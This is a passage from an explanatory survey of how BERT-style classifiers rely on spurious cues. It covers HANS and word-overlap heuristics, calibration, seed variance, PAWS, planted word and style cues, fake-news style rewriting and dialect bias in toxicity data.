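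The inference is plausible, but the experiment is partly circular because the score favours examples on which the model settled early. BERT's weights were also fixed during the first pass, which is the period measured, so the result describes how quickly the added network learned from BERT's existing vectors.

Their clearest evidence about a single token comes from a cue they planted. They put an unusual form of double quotation mark, which is rare in MultiNLI, at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples, and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the data. Its accuracy on the normal test set barely fell, from 82.4% without the planted cue to 82.0% with it. But when every hypothesis in a harder test set began with the mark, the model labelled them all as entailments. One token can override everything else in the input if it is a reliable enough cue. Natural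 cues such as "not" in ARCT are far less reliable.

### Does a model's confidence reveal the problem?

A classifier's probabilities might be expected to warn users when it relies on a cue. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

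ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b. A perfect ECE is 0, but a model can reach it while relying entirely on a cue. Suppose the style-based classifier from the first section is always 90% confident. It is right 90% of the time on the ordinary test set, so its ECE is 0. On the reversed set it is still 90% confident but right only 10% of the time, so its ECE is 0.8.

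In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) looked for this pattern in five pretrained models fine-tuned on eight datasets. Using Du and colleagues' method, they counted predictions whose most influential words were near the top of the LMI ranking. They report that BERT and RoBERTa relied more on cues than two later models, DeBERTa and BART, yet appeared better calibrated. Their results, averaged over the eight datasets, only partly support this.

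| Model | Cue-based predictions | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4% | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa | 82.8% | 0.21 |
| ALBERT | 82.2% | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa | 80.4% | 0.17 |
| BART | 79.6% | 0.20 |

BERT relied most on cues, but its calibration was no better than BART's. RoBERTa was the best calibrated and relied on fewer cues than DeBERTa. On TREC, a dataset of questions, BERT had the highest share of cue-based predictions (97.4%) and by far the worst expected calibration error (0.39).

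Some of the ECE values are also puzzling. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two labels, BERT's F1 score was about 92% and its ECE was 0.44. Both can be true only if BERT's average confidence in its correct answers was at most about 61%, which doesn't fit the overconfidence that Bihani and Rayz describe. They also count cues broadly, including "awesome" in "This is awesome!", a word that a good classifier should use.

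The news-topic dataset AG News illustrates the point better. All five models had an ECE of only 0.01 on it, although 92% to 97% of their predictions were cue-based. The cues usually led to the right answer, so high confidence was usually justified. But they also caused errors, such as classifying a story about US diplomacy with "oil-rich" Venezuela as business instead of world news.

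## What happens when shared words no longer mean entailment?

Hypothesis-only tests can't expose word overlap as a cue, because overlap depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. In MultiNLI, a premise usually entails a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. A classifier could therefore do well on such pairs by checking for shared words and ignoring their order.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set built to test whether BERT treats shared words as a sign of entailment. Its sentence pairs have very high word overlap, but the premise entails the hypothesis in exactly half of them.

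### Three rules that usually work

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MultiNLI follow three simple rules, which they call heuristics. The table shows each rule beside a sentence pair for which it gives the wrong answer.

| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
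| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The rules are nested, because a complete clause of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run overlaps fully with the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted how often each rule holds in the MultiNLI training data.

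| Heuristic | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it | Share it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The overlap rule gives the wrong label for 261 of the 392,702 training examples, or less than 0.1%, so fine-tuning does little to push the model towards a better rule. In 133 of those 261 counterexamples, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". These are weaker evidence against the overlap rule because a model can get them right with another cue, by treating such a negation as a sign of contradiction. That leaves few examples like "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which doesn't entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

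### How HANS works

For each heuristic, HANS has five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each of the 30 templates has 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000.

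The HANS vocabulary rules out some easier explanations for a model's answers. Almost any of its nouns makes a sensible subject or object for its verbs, so there are no hypotheses like "The book read the student", which a model could reject as implausible without using the premise. Where a template depends on a verb's grammar, the verb appears at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each pattern the template needs. For example, "believed" must appear at least 50 times with a noun after it ("believed the lawyer") and at least 50 times with a clause ("believed the lawyer saw the officer").

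HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the difference between neutral and contradiction is often unclear in these sentences. Given "The judge helped the actor," the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, because they may have helped each other, or a contradiction, because most readers would assume that the help went one way. The model still chooses among its three usual labels, and both neutral and contradiction count as non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues also tried adding the two labels' probabilities together and merging the labels before training, but neither made much difference.

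The overall score on HANS is easy to misread. Let e be a model's accuracy on the entailment examples and n its accuracy on the rest. Since the two halves are the same size,

score = (e + n) / 2

A model that always answers "entailment" has e = 100% and n = 0%, so it scores 50% overall. A model that guesses at random also scores about 50%, so the two separate figures are needed to tell these behaviours apart. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an overall score of 52.4% for BERT-base, but only 9.5% on the non-entailment examples for lexical overlap. For the small LLM Gemma 3 1B, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives an overall score of 52.3%, which could come from either behaviour.

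### BERT's results

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI, where it reached 84% accuracy. On HANS, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether treating shared words as a sign of entailment gave the right answer.

| Heuristic | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

These six figures average 55%. The non-entailment scores varied a lot between grammatical constructions, as the next table shows for 12 of the 15. On the other three, BERT scored between 0% and 10%.

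| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
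| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| Clause after "heard" | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
| Phrase after the subject | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| Clause under "if" or "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 49% |
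| Main clause beside it | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| Clause under "said" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| "Or" | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
| "Probably" | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

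BERT's two highest scores were 49% on clauses under "if" and "unless" and 39% on conjunctions. It also got 100% of the entailments that matched the "if" and "unless" pairs right, such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran", so it was distinguishing "because" from "if" about half the time. With conjunctions, however, it answered "entailment" for 77% of the pairs where that was correct and 61% of those where it wasn't, so much of its 39% may reflect a general reluctance to call these pairs entailments.

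People find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they don't make BERT's mistakes. On HANS, 95 crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%, while crowd workers on MultiNLI averaged 92%. The HANS crowd workers scored about the same on entailments (75%) as on non-entailments (77%). If they had been following the heuristics, their accuracy on non-entailments would have been much lower.

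### Is the data or the architecture to blame?

A model may fail on HANS because MultiNLI lacks the evidence it needs to learn from, or because its architecture can't represent the relevant grammar. McCoy and colleagues also tested three older models. One that ignored word order and one that read the words in sequence both scored 3% or less on every kind of non-entailment. The third, SPINN, received each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input and scored 6% on subsequences and 11% on constituents. The team takes this as a sign that MultiNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics for a model equipped to use it, though with scores this low, it can't be much.

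They attribute BERT's failures mostly to the data. Earlier work had found that BERT-base is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. It still scored 0% on subject-object swaps, but they think fine-tuning on a corpus as small as MultiNLI is unlikely to have erased that ability.

They tested this by adding 30,000 new examples from the same 30 templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The model that ignores word order still reached only 26% on the non-entailment overlap examples, because its architecture can't distinguish a sentence from the same sentence with its subject and object swapped.

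To test whether BERT had simply memorised the templates, the team ran five more experiments, each time leaving six templates out of the added data and testing on those six. BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps it hadn't trained on and 84% on relative clauses, so some of what it learned carried over. But when the added data contained passives with only one label, entailed or non-entailed, BERT scored 0% on passives with the other label. It seems to have learned that passives always have the label it had seen. When the team left out clauses introduced by "unless" and "because", BERT scored 100% on the "unless" type but only 3% on the "because" type, which it had handled perfectly before the new examples replaced one overly broad rule with another.

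The added data also helped on a different test of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Accuracy on non-entailment rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest this is because most HANS sentences are short.

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tests whether BERT lacks grammatical information or has it but hasn't learned from MultiNLI to use it. If BERT has the information, training on a few examples of one construction should improve performance on others. If it doesn't, it would need to learn each construction separately.

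A program swapped subjects and objects in MultiNLI sentences to create new training pairs. For example, it paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair neutral. Adding 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, produced a perfect score on HANS's subject-object swaps. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy on all non-entailment overlap examples rose from 28% to 73%. Accuracy on the prepositional phrase examples rose from 41% to 89%, although the new pairs weren't designed to teach them. Adding pairs with shuffled words and random labels didn't help, so the gain came from the grammatical contrast.

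This supports blaming the data for most constructions, but not for passives, since BERT still got only 13% of them right. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not have given BERT a good enough representation of the passive. Accuracy also fell on examples where the overlap rule gives the right answer.

### One hundred runs of the same model

Min and colleagues' starting figure of 28% is an average over 100 runs of ordinary fine-tuning, while the 16% in the original HANS study came from a single run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran the 100 runs to see how much the results depend on chance. Every run used the same pretrained BERT-base weights and MultiNLI examples, and the runs differed only in the random initial weights of the added classification layer and the order of the training examples.

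The runs performed very similarly on MultiNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. But on HANS examples with word overlap and no entailment, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

| Construction (not entailed) | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
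| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The original 0% on subject-object swaps was therefore an unlucky result, but even the best run got a third of them wrong. Accuracy varied much less between runs on the other two heuristics, from 1% to 14% on subsequences and from 3% to 24% on constituents.

The way HANS was built makes these swings larger. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of a model's accuracy across runs into two parts. Let cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. For N examples,

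Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) · [ Σ Var(cᵢ) + Σ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) ]

The first sum is the variation in each individual example's result. The second covers all pairs of different examples, and is large if a run tends to get both examples in a pair right or both wrong. In ten runs each of several models, the second sum dominated in unstable test sets such as HANS.

If results on the 1,000 subject-object swaps were independent, with a 19% chance of success on each, accuracy would have a standard deviation of about √(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000), or 1.2 points. Across the 100 runs, the standard deviation was actually 17 points, about what five independent examples would give. Generating more sentences from the same template would therefore hardly make a single run's score more reliable.

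### Two regions of the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can lead to many different sets of weights that are equally good for MultiNLI, and that chance determines which one a run reaches. The loss, which is the error that training reduces, depends on all of a model's weights. One can picture it as a surface where each location is a possible set of weights and the height is the loss there. A training run moves downhill until it settles in a low region.

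Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this surface for the same 100 runs. They took two fine-tuned models with weights θ_A and θ_B and mixed them in varying proportions:

θ_α = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the weights move in a straight line from B to A. If the loss rises along the way, there is a barrier between the two models, with a height of

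max over α of [ L(θ_α) − (α·L(θ_A) + (1 − α)·L(θ_B)) ]

where L is the loss on MultiNLI. The team used a slightly stricter measure, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, and grouped together runs with low barriers between them. They found two groups.

| Group | Runs | MultiNLI | HANS overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

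All 12 runs in the smaller group scored below 16% on the HANS examples. The grouping used only the loss on MultiNLI, so a run's loss on ordinary data gives some indication of how it will behave when shared words no longer mean entailment.

Juneja and colleagues interpret the smaller group as models that treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, and the larger group as models that use grammar but tend to follow the constituent heuristic. The smaller group tended to score better on the non-entailed constituent examples. Those higher scores are hard to explain if the models relied only on shared words, because the overlap rule also gets all of those examples wrong.

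The team found curved paths of nearly constant loss between the two regions, and the models along those paths did poorly on the HANS overlap examples. RoBERTa showed no clear groups. BERT also showed none, apart from one slight outlier, when the team trained the classification layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. The groups are therefore specific to BERT trained without that first step.

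Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the runs diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst runs on the HANS overlap examples and combined the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of another. Combining a good run with a bad one barely affected MultiNLI accuracy if the switch came in the first three quarters of the network. Later switches caused a clear drop, while combining two good runs or two bad runs caused almost none. The good and bad runs therefore seem to process sentences similarly until the last few layers.

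### PAWS, a similar test for paraphrases

Word overlap is also a cue when a classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has over 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labeled as duplicate or not. About 1,000 of the pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) introduced PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a dataset of sentence pairs that share many of the same words but often differ in meaning. A typical pair is "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York".

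A program makes such pairs by labelling each word in a real sentence with its part of speech or, for names, as a person, place or organisation. It then rearranges the words so that each position keeps the same type of word. New York and Florida, for example, can swap positions because both are places. The program scores the possible new sentences with a language model and keeps the best one if it is at least nearly as probable as the original, which removes most of the nonsensical sentences.

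Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so the team also needed paraphrases with high word overlap. For Wikipedia, they made these by translating the sentences into German and back. People corrected or rejected the swapped sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair had the same meaning. The team kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. The full dataset has 108,463 pairs, including 12,665 based on Quora questions.

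BERT-base, fine-tuned on QQP, scored 90.5% on QQP's test set and 33.5% on 677 Quora pairs from PAWS. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports similar figures of 91.3% and 32.2%. As with HANS, the baseline is a model that always gives the answer the cue suggests. Only about 31% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases, so BERT did hardly better than a model that called every pair a paraphrase.

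Training on PAWS pairs helped here too. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 of them to the QQP training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0%, and its accuracy on QQP did not change. A simpler model that mostly ignores word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS.

Juneja and colleagues also found two groups among 100 BERT models fine-tuned on QQP, and a model's group predicted its performance on PAWS. But the groups' average F1 scores differed only slightly (43.6% and 42.4%), so this is much weaker evidence than the MultiNLI result.

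### Are template sentences a fair test?

HANS sentences are unlike most of the MultiNLI sentences BERT saw during fine-tuning. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that MultiNLI sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens and share only one or two of them with the sentence they are paired with, whereas HANS sentences are shorter and share all but one or two. BERT might therefore fail on HANS because the sentences are unfamiliar, not because it relies on word overlap.

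Joshi and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing HANS with MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also appear in the premise.

| Test examples | BERT-base, entailment | BERT-base, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% |
| High-overlap pairs from MultiNLI | 96.4% | 82.5% |

The difference between the two labels is 86 points on HANS but 14 on the MultiNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS requires understanding constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably".

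However, unfamiliar constructions alone can't explain why nearly all of BERT's errors go in the same direction. They should also make its entailment judgements unreliable, but those were almost perfect. BERT showed the same bias on PAWS, which starts from real sentences that people checked.

In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) offer a way to reconcile these results. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI and tested it on SNLI, where people wrote all the hypotheses. They sorted the pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise.

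| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80–99% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60–79% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40–59% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20–39% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| 1–19% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| 0% | 61.6% | 95.2% |

When every word in the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, BERT did about as badly on sentences written by people as on HANS. One such pair is "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and "The young man is giving the old man a hug". But a single new word in the hypothesis was often enough for BERT to get the answer right, which would explain the much better results on Joshi and colleagues' pairs if most of them contained a new word. The failure is therefore real but mostly limited to pairs with full overlap. BERT's score may also somewhat overstate the failure, because Gururangan and colleagues found that non-entailments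 with full overlap are rare in SNLI, so even a few mislabelled entailments among them could lower the score.

Template-based tests such as HANS can also make a model look better than it is. RoBERTa-base got 48.2% of the non-entailment examples in HANS right, but only 17.6% of the non-entailment examples with full word overlap in SNLI.

The lower rows of the table show a bias in the opposite direction, which HANS can't detect because its pairs all have high overlap. When the sentences shared few words, BERT tended to reject correct entailments. For example, "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" entails "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game", although the two have almost no words in common. BERT correctly classified only 55.5% of the entailments with the lowest non-zero overlap.

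## Does writing style mislead BERT as much as words do?

Style is harder to study than the word, phrase and sentence-overlap cues in the previous sections because it runs through a whole text, so researchers can't blank it out or count it as they can with "not". In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou and colleagues got around this by planting word cues and style cues in the same datasets. At full strength, the style cues misled BERT about as much as a single word did, and they kept more of their effect when the team weakened both kinds of cue.

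### Seven planted cues

Besides style cues, the benchmark has occurrence cues, which are particular words, and concept cues, which depend on the subjects a text discusses.

| Class | Goes with high labels | Goes with low labels |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | the word "honestly" | no "honestly" |
| Occurrence | one of 15 synonyms, such as "frankly speaking" | none of them |
| Occurrence | the name of a country | the name of a city |
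| Style | formal writing | casual writing |
| Style | the manner of Shakespeare | the manner of Hemingway |
| Concept | a comment on a beer's aroma | a comment on its appearance |
| Concept | praise for the aroma | criticism of the aroma |

The team added the occurrence and style cues to Yelp, a dataset of reviews with one to five stars, and GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion. From GoEmotions, they kept four labels, which they ordered by intensity: neutral, amusement, joy and excitement. This left only 1,619 training texts and 680 test texts. They added the concept cues to Beer, where the task is to predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), using 2,000 training reviews.

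For the style cues, the LLM Llama-2-70B rewrote every text in the required style. This was slow, so the Yelp training set for style cues has only 4,500 reviews, compared with 9,500 for occurrence cues. The team fine-tuned BERT-base five times for each cue and averaged the results.

### How the cue depends on the label

The word "honestly" in the Yelp reviews shows how the method works. Zhou and colleagues first deleted the word wherever it already occurred. They then inserted it at the start of a random sentence, with a probability that rises with the number of stars r:

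p(honestly | r) = λ · (r − 1) / 4

λ sets the strength of the cue in the training data and takes the values 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The ordinary test set always has λ = 1, and the other test set reverses the probabilities.

| Stars | Training, λ = 1 | Training, λ = 0.6 | Ordinary test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
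| 4 | 75% | 45% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |

At λ = 1, 40% of the reviews with "honestly" have five stars, and 40% of those without it have one star. A classifier that used only this word would do best by predicting five stars when it is present and one star when it is absent. It would score 40% on the ordinary test set, because it would get every one-star and five-star review right and all the others wrong, and 0% on the reversed set.

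Lowering λ makes "honestly" rarer and its absence less informative, but its presence remains just as informative. Because all five ratings are equally common, the share of "honestly" reviews that have r stars is (r − 1)/10 regardless of λ, so the word still rules out one star. At λ = 0.6 it occurs in 30% of reviews, compared with 50% at λ = 1, and 29% of the reviews without it have one star, down from 40%. The same holds for formal writing and for Shakespearean style, which the team assigned with the same probabilities.

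### Results at full strength

The table shows BERT's accuracy after training with λ = 1.

| Cue | Yelp, ordinary | Yelp, reversed | GoEmotions, ordinary | GoEmotions, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Synonyms | 63.5% | 44.8% | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| Country or city | 65.0% | 38.1% | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Formal or casual | 60.8% | 41.5% | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4% | 33.3% | 73.7% | 18.7% |

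On Yelp, author style and "honestly" both produced a cue gap of 27 points, and formality produced one of 19. On GoEmotions, the gaps were 71 points for "honestly", 59 for formality and 55 for author style. The 15 synonymous phrases misled BERT less than "honestly" did, probably because each appeared in far fewer training texts.

The concept cues had smaller effects. Accuracy on Beer fell from 78.8% to 66.4% when the cue was whether a review also discussed aroma or appearance. It fell from 91.2% to 69.5% when the aroma rating matched the palate rating in the training data but not in the test data.

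BERT still used the rest of the text in the Yelp reviews. It scored 36.4% on the reversed set, far above the 0% that a classifier using only "honestly" would score. On GoEmotions, however, two of the reversed scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels.

Accuracy probably makes the GoEmotions result look worse than it is. The word "honestly" appeared in no neutral training texts but in every neutral text in the reversed test set. If neutral texts are the largest group, as they are in the full dataset, errors on that label would lower accuracy sharply. Macro F1, which gives every label equal weight, fell by 48 points for "honestly", 49 for formality and 45 for author style. By that measure, the style cues were about as harmful as the word.

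Training with the cue also hurt BERT somewhat on reviews that lacked it, because BERT had learned to treat a missing "honestly" as evidence for a low rating. On Yelp reviews without the word, BERT scored 54.0% after training at λ = 1 and 61.0% after training at λ = 0.6.

### Style keeps more of its effect when the cue is weaker

The next table gives the cue gap in accuracy, in points, for each training strength.

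| Cue | Yelp, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | GoEmotions, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 27.0 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 71.2 | 30.8 | 5.5 |
| Synonyms | 18.7 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 40.8 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Country or city | 26.9 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 57.8 | 12.8 | 5.3 |
| Formal or casual | 19.3 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 58.8 | 23.0 | 12.6 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 27.1 | 11.6 | 7.2 | 55.0 | 36.3 | 18.6 |

On GoEmotions, the gap for "honestly" shrank to a thirteenth of its original size at λ = 0.6, but the gap for author style shrank only to a third. Chance is unlikely to explain the 13-point difference between the two cues, because the variances Zhou and colleagues report imply a standard deviation across runs of at most about four points.

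The country or city cue is the fairest comparison for the style cues because both kinds of cue put one of two signals in every text, whereas "honestly" is missing from many texts. On GoEmotions at λ = 0.6, the gap for formality was 2.4 times as large as the country or city gap, and the gap for author style was 3.5 times as large. On Yelp, only author style had a larger gap than the country or city cue. BERT also had half as many training reviews for the style cues there, which may have made it more dependent on them.

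Style might last longer for two reasons. It leaves traces in nearly every sentence, so a classifier has many chances to pick it up. Rewriting may also blur the content. BERT scored only 73.7% on GoEmotions with author styles even when the cue was helping it, compared with about 90% for every other cue. If Hemingway's style makes joy hard to tell from amusement, style makes up more of what the classifier can still learn from. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

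Even the weakest setting, λ = 0.6, is strong compared with real data, because "honestly" still rules out one rating completely, whereas the best single-word cue in ARCT was right 61% of the time when it applied. A cue at λ = 1 is a stress test, since it is always present at one end of the scale and never at the other. The small gaps at 0.6 are a better guide to ordinary word cues, and they suggest that BERT handles a single irrelevant word fairly well if enough training texts break the pattern.

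### BERT learned a category, not a list of names

The country or city cue was a sentence at the start of each text, such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo." The training data used 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test data used 46 other countries and 40 other cities. BERT saw none of the test names during fine-tuning, so it could not have memorised which ones went with high ratings, but the gap on Yelp was still as large as for "honestly".

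Zhou and colleagues checked this with SHAP, which compares a model's outputs with different combinations of words present to estimate how much each word raises or lowers a prediction. On 100 Yelp test reviews, country names on average raised BERT's five-star score by 0.19 and lowered its one-star score by 0.11. City names on average lowered the five-star score by 0.11 and raised the one-star score by 0.10.

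Pretraining probably made this possible, since most of these names were already in the Wikipedia text used to pretrain BERT. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that related words have similar vectors in a pretrained encoder and that fine-tuning can move them. In RoBERTa, the words with vectors closest to "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". After the model was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews in which every review with "movie" was negative, the closest words included "flawed" and "disappointing". If country names start out close together, fine-tuning on some of them could easily shift the rest as well.

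This makes word cues harder to remove than they seem. If a developer found the 150 country names in the training data and deleted them from incoming texts, the classifier would still favour reviews from the other 46 countries. However, the cue was easy to find because the fixed sentence always put the name in the same place.

### Did the rewriting change more than the style?

Having an LLM rewrite a review can change it far more than a small edit like inserting "honestly". Llama-2-70B was told to keep the original meaning when rewriting in a formal or casual style, but for Shakespeare and Hemingway it was told only to write as that author would.

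Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the rewritten texts with the originals on a five-point scale, where 4 means 75% similar and 5 means 100% similar. For similarity of attitude, the Yelp rewrites scored 4.10 for formal writing, 4.12 for Shakespeare and 5.00 for Hemingway. The team considers these scores very high, but a review that keeps only 75% of its attitude could easily move from four stars to three. Some of the averages are also suspiciously round. To average 5.00 over thousands of reviews, GPT-4 must have given almost all of them a 5, so it may not have been checking closely.

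Random changes of meaning would lower both test scores and leave the gap roughly intact. Changes in one direction would be more serious, because they could produce a gap even for a classifier that judged only the content. Suppose Hemingway's bluntness makes every review sound harsher. The harsher tone would agree with the label in the ordinary test set, where Hemingway's style is paired with low ratings, but contradict it in the reversed set, where the style is paired with high ratings. The team accepts that labels may have shifted for reviews with middling ratings but doesn't think this affects its conclusions.

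Llama-2-70B may also have left traces of its own, such as an opening phrase it often uses in formal texts. Because Llama wrote the texts in both styles of each pair, only a trace that differs between the two styles could help BERT. BERT would then be using a word or a length as well as a style. Style and word cues overlap anyway, since words like "doth" and "thine" are enough to identify the imitation Shakespeare.

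The basic result also holds when an LLM other than Llama rewrites the texts. In *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026), which used rewritten film reviews, BERT's worst-group accuracy was only about 27% when style matched the label in 90% of the training texts.

### Fake news in the style of CNN

Style cues also arise without anyone planting them. Unreliable news sites often write more sensationally than established ones, so a classifier trained to detect fake news can learn to judge articles by their tone. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) tested this in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*. They fine-tuned encoders on ordinary articles, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the real test articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and the fake ones in the style of CNN.

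The experiments used three datasets, each with half real and half fake articles. PolitiFact has 450 articles on politics, GossipCop has 7,916 on celebrities, and LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) has 7,500, mostly on politics. The table gives macro F1, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | BERT, original | BERT, swapped | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 85.0% | 72.3% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
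| GossipCop | 74.5% | 69.0% | 74.1% | 71.0% |
| LUN | 81.0% | 56.4% | 82.1% | 52.5% |

On LUN, RoBERTa did little better than chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that this dataset encourages models to rely on style because its fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each with a recognisable style. The drop on GossipCop was only three to six points, so the strength of natural style cues varies greatly between datasets.

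Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites findings from 2023 that fake-news detectors tend to call real articles fake once an LLM has paraphrased them. But Wu and colleagues also tried a different tabloid, *The Sun*, for the real articles and kept CNN for the fake ones. BERT then scored 68.5% on LUN instead of 56.4%, and RoBERTa scored 68.3% instead of 52.5%. GPT-3.5 had rewritten every article in both cases, so the difference must come from how it imitated the two tabloids, which could include invented details as well as tone.

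A sensational tone is weak evidence of falsehood. The same 2026 paper cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which stylistic features separated extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78, but fake news from real news with an F1 of only 0.46. An encoder trained on articles from reliable and unreliable publishers may therefore learn to recognise the kind of publisher rather than whether a story is true. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) finds that style rewriting also misleads prompted LLMs.

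### Dialect and toxic language

A dialect can also act as a style cue, which directly affects the people who write in it. In datasets for detecting toxic language, annotators have often labeled texts in African American English as toxic. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) describes a dataset in which 94% of the texts that a dialect model identified as African American English were labeled toxic, compared with 36% of those identified as standard American English.

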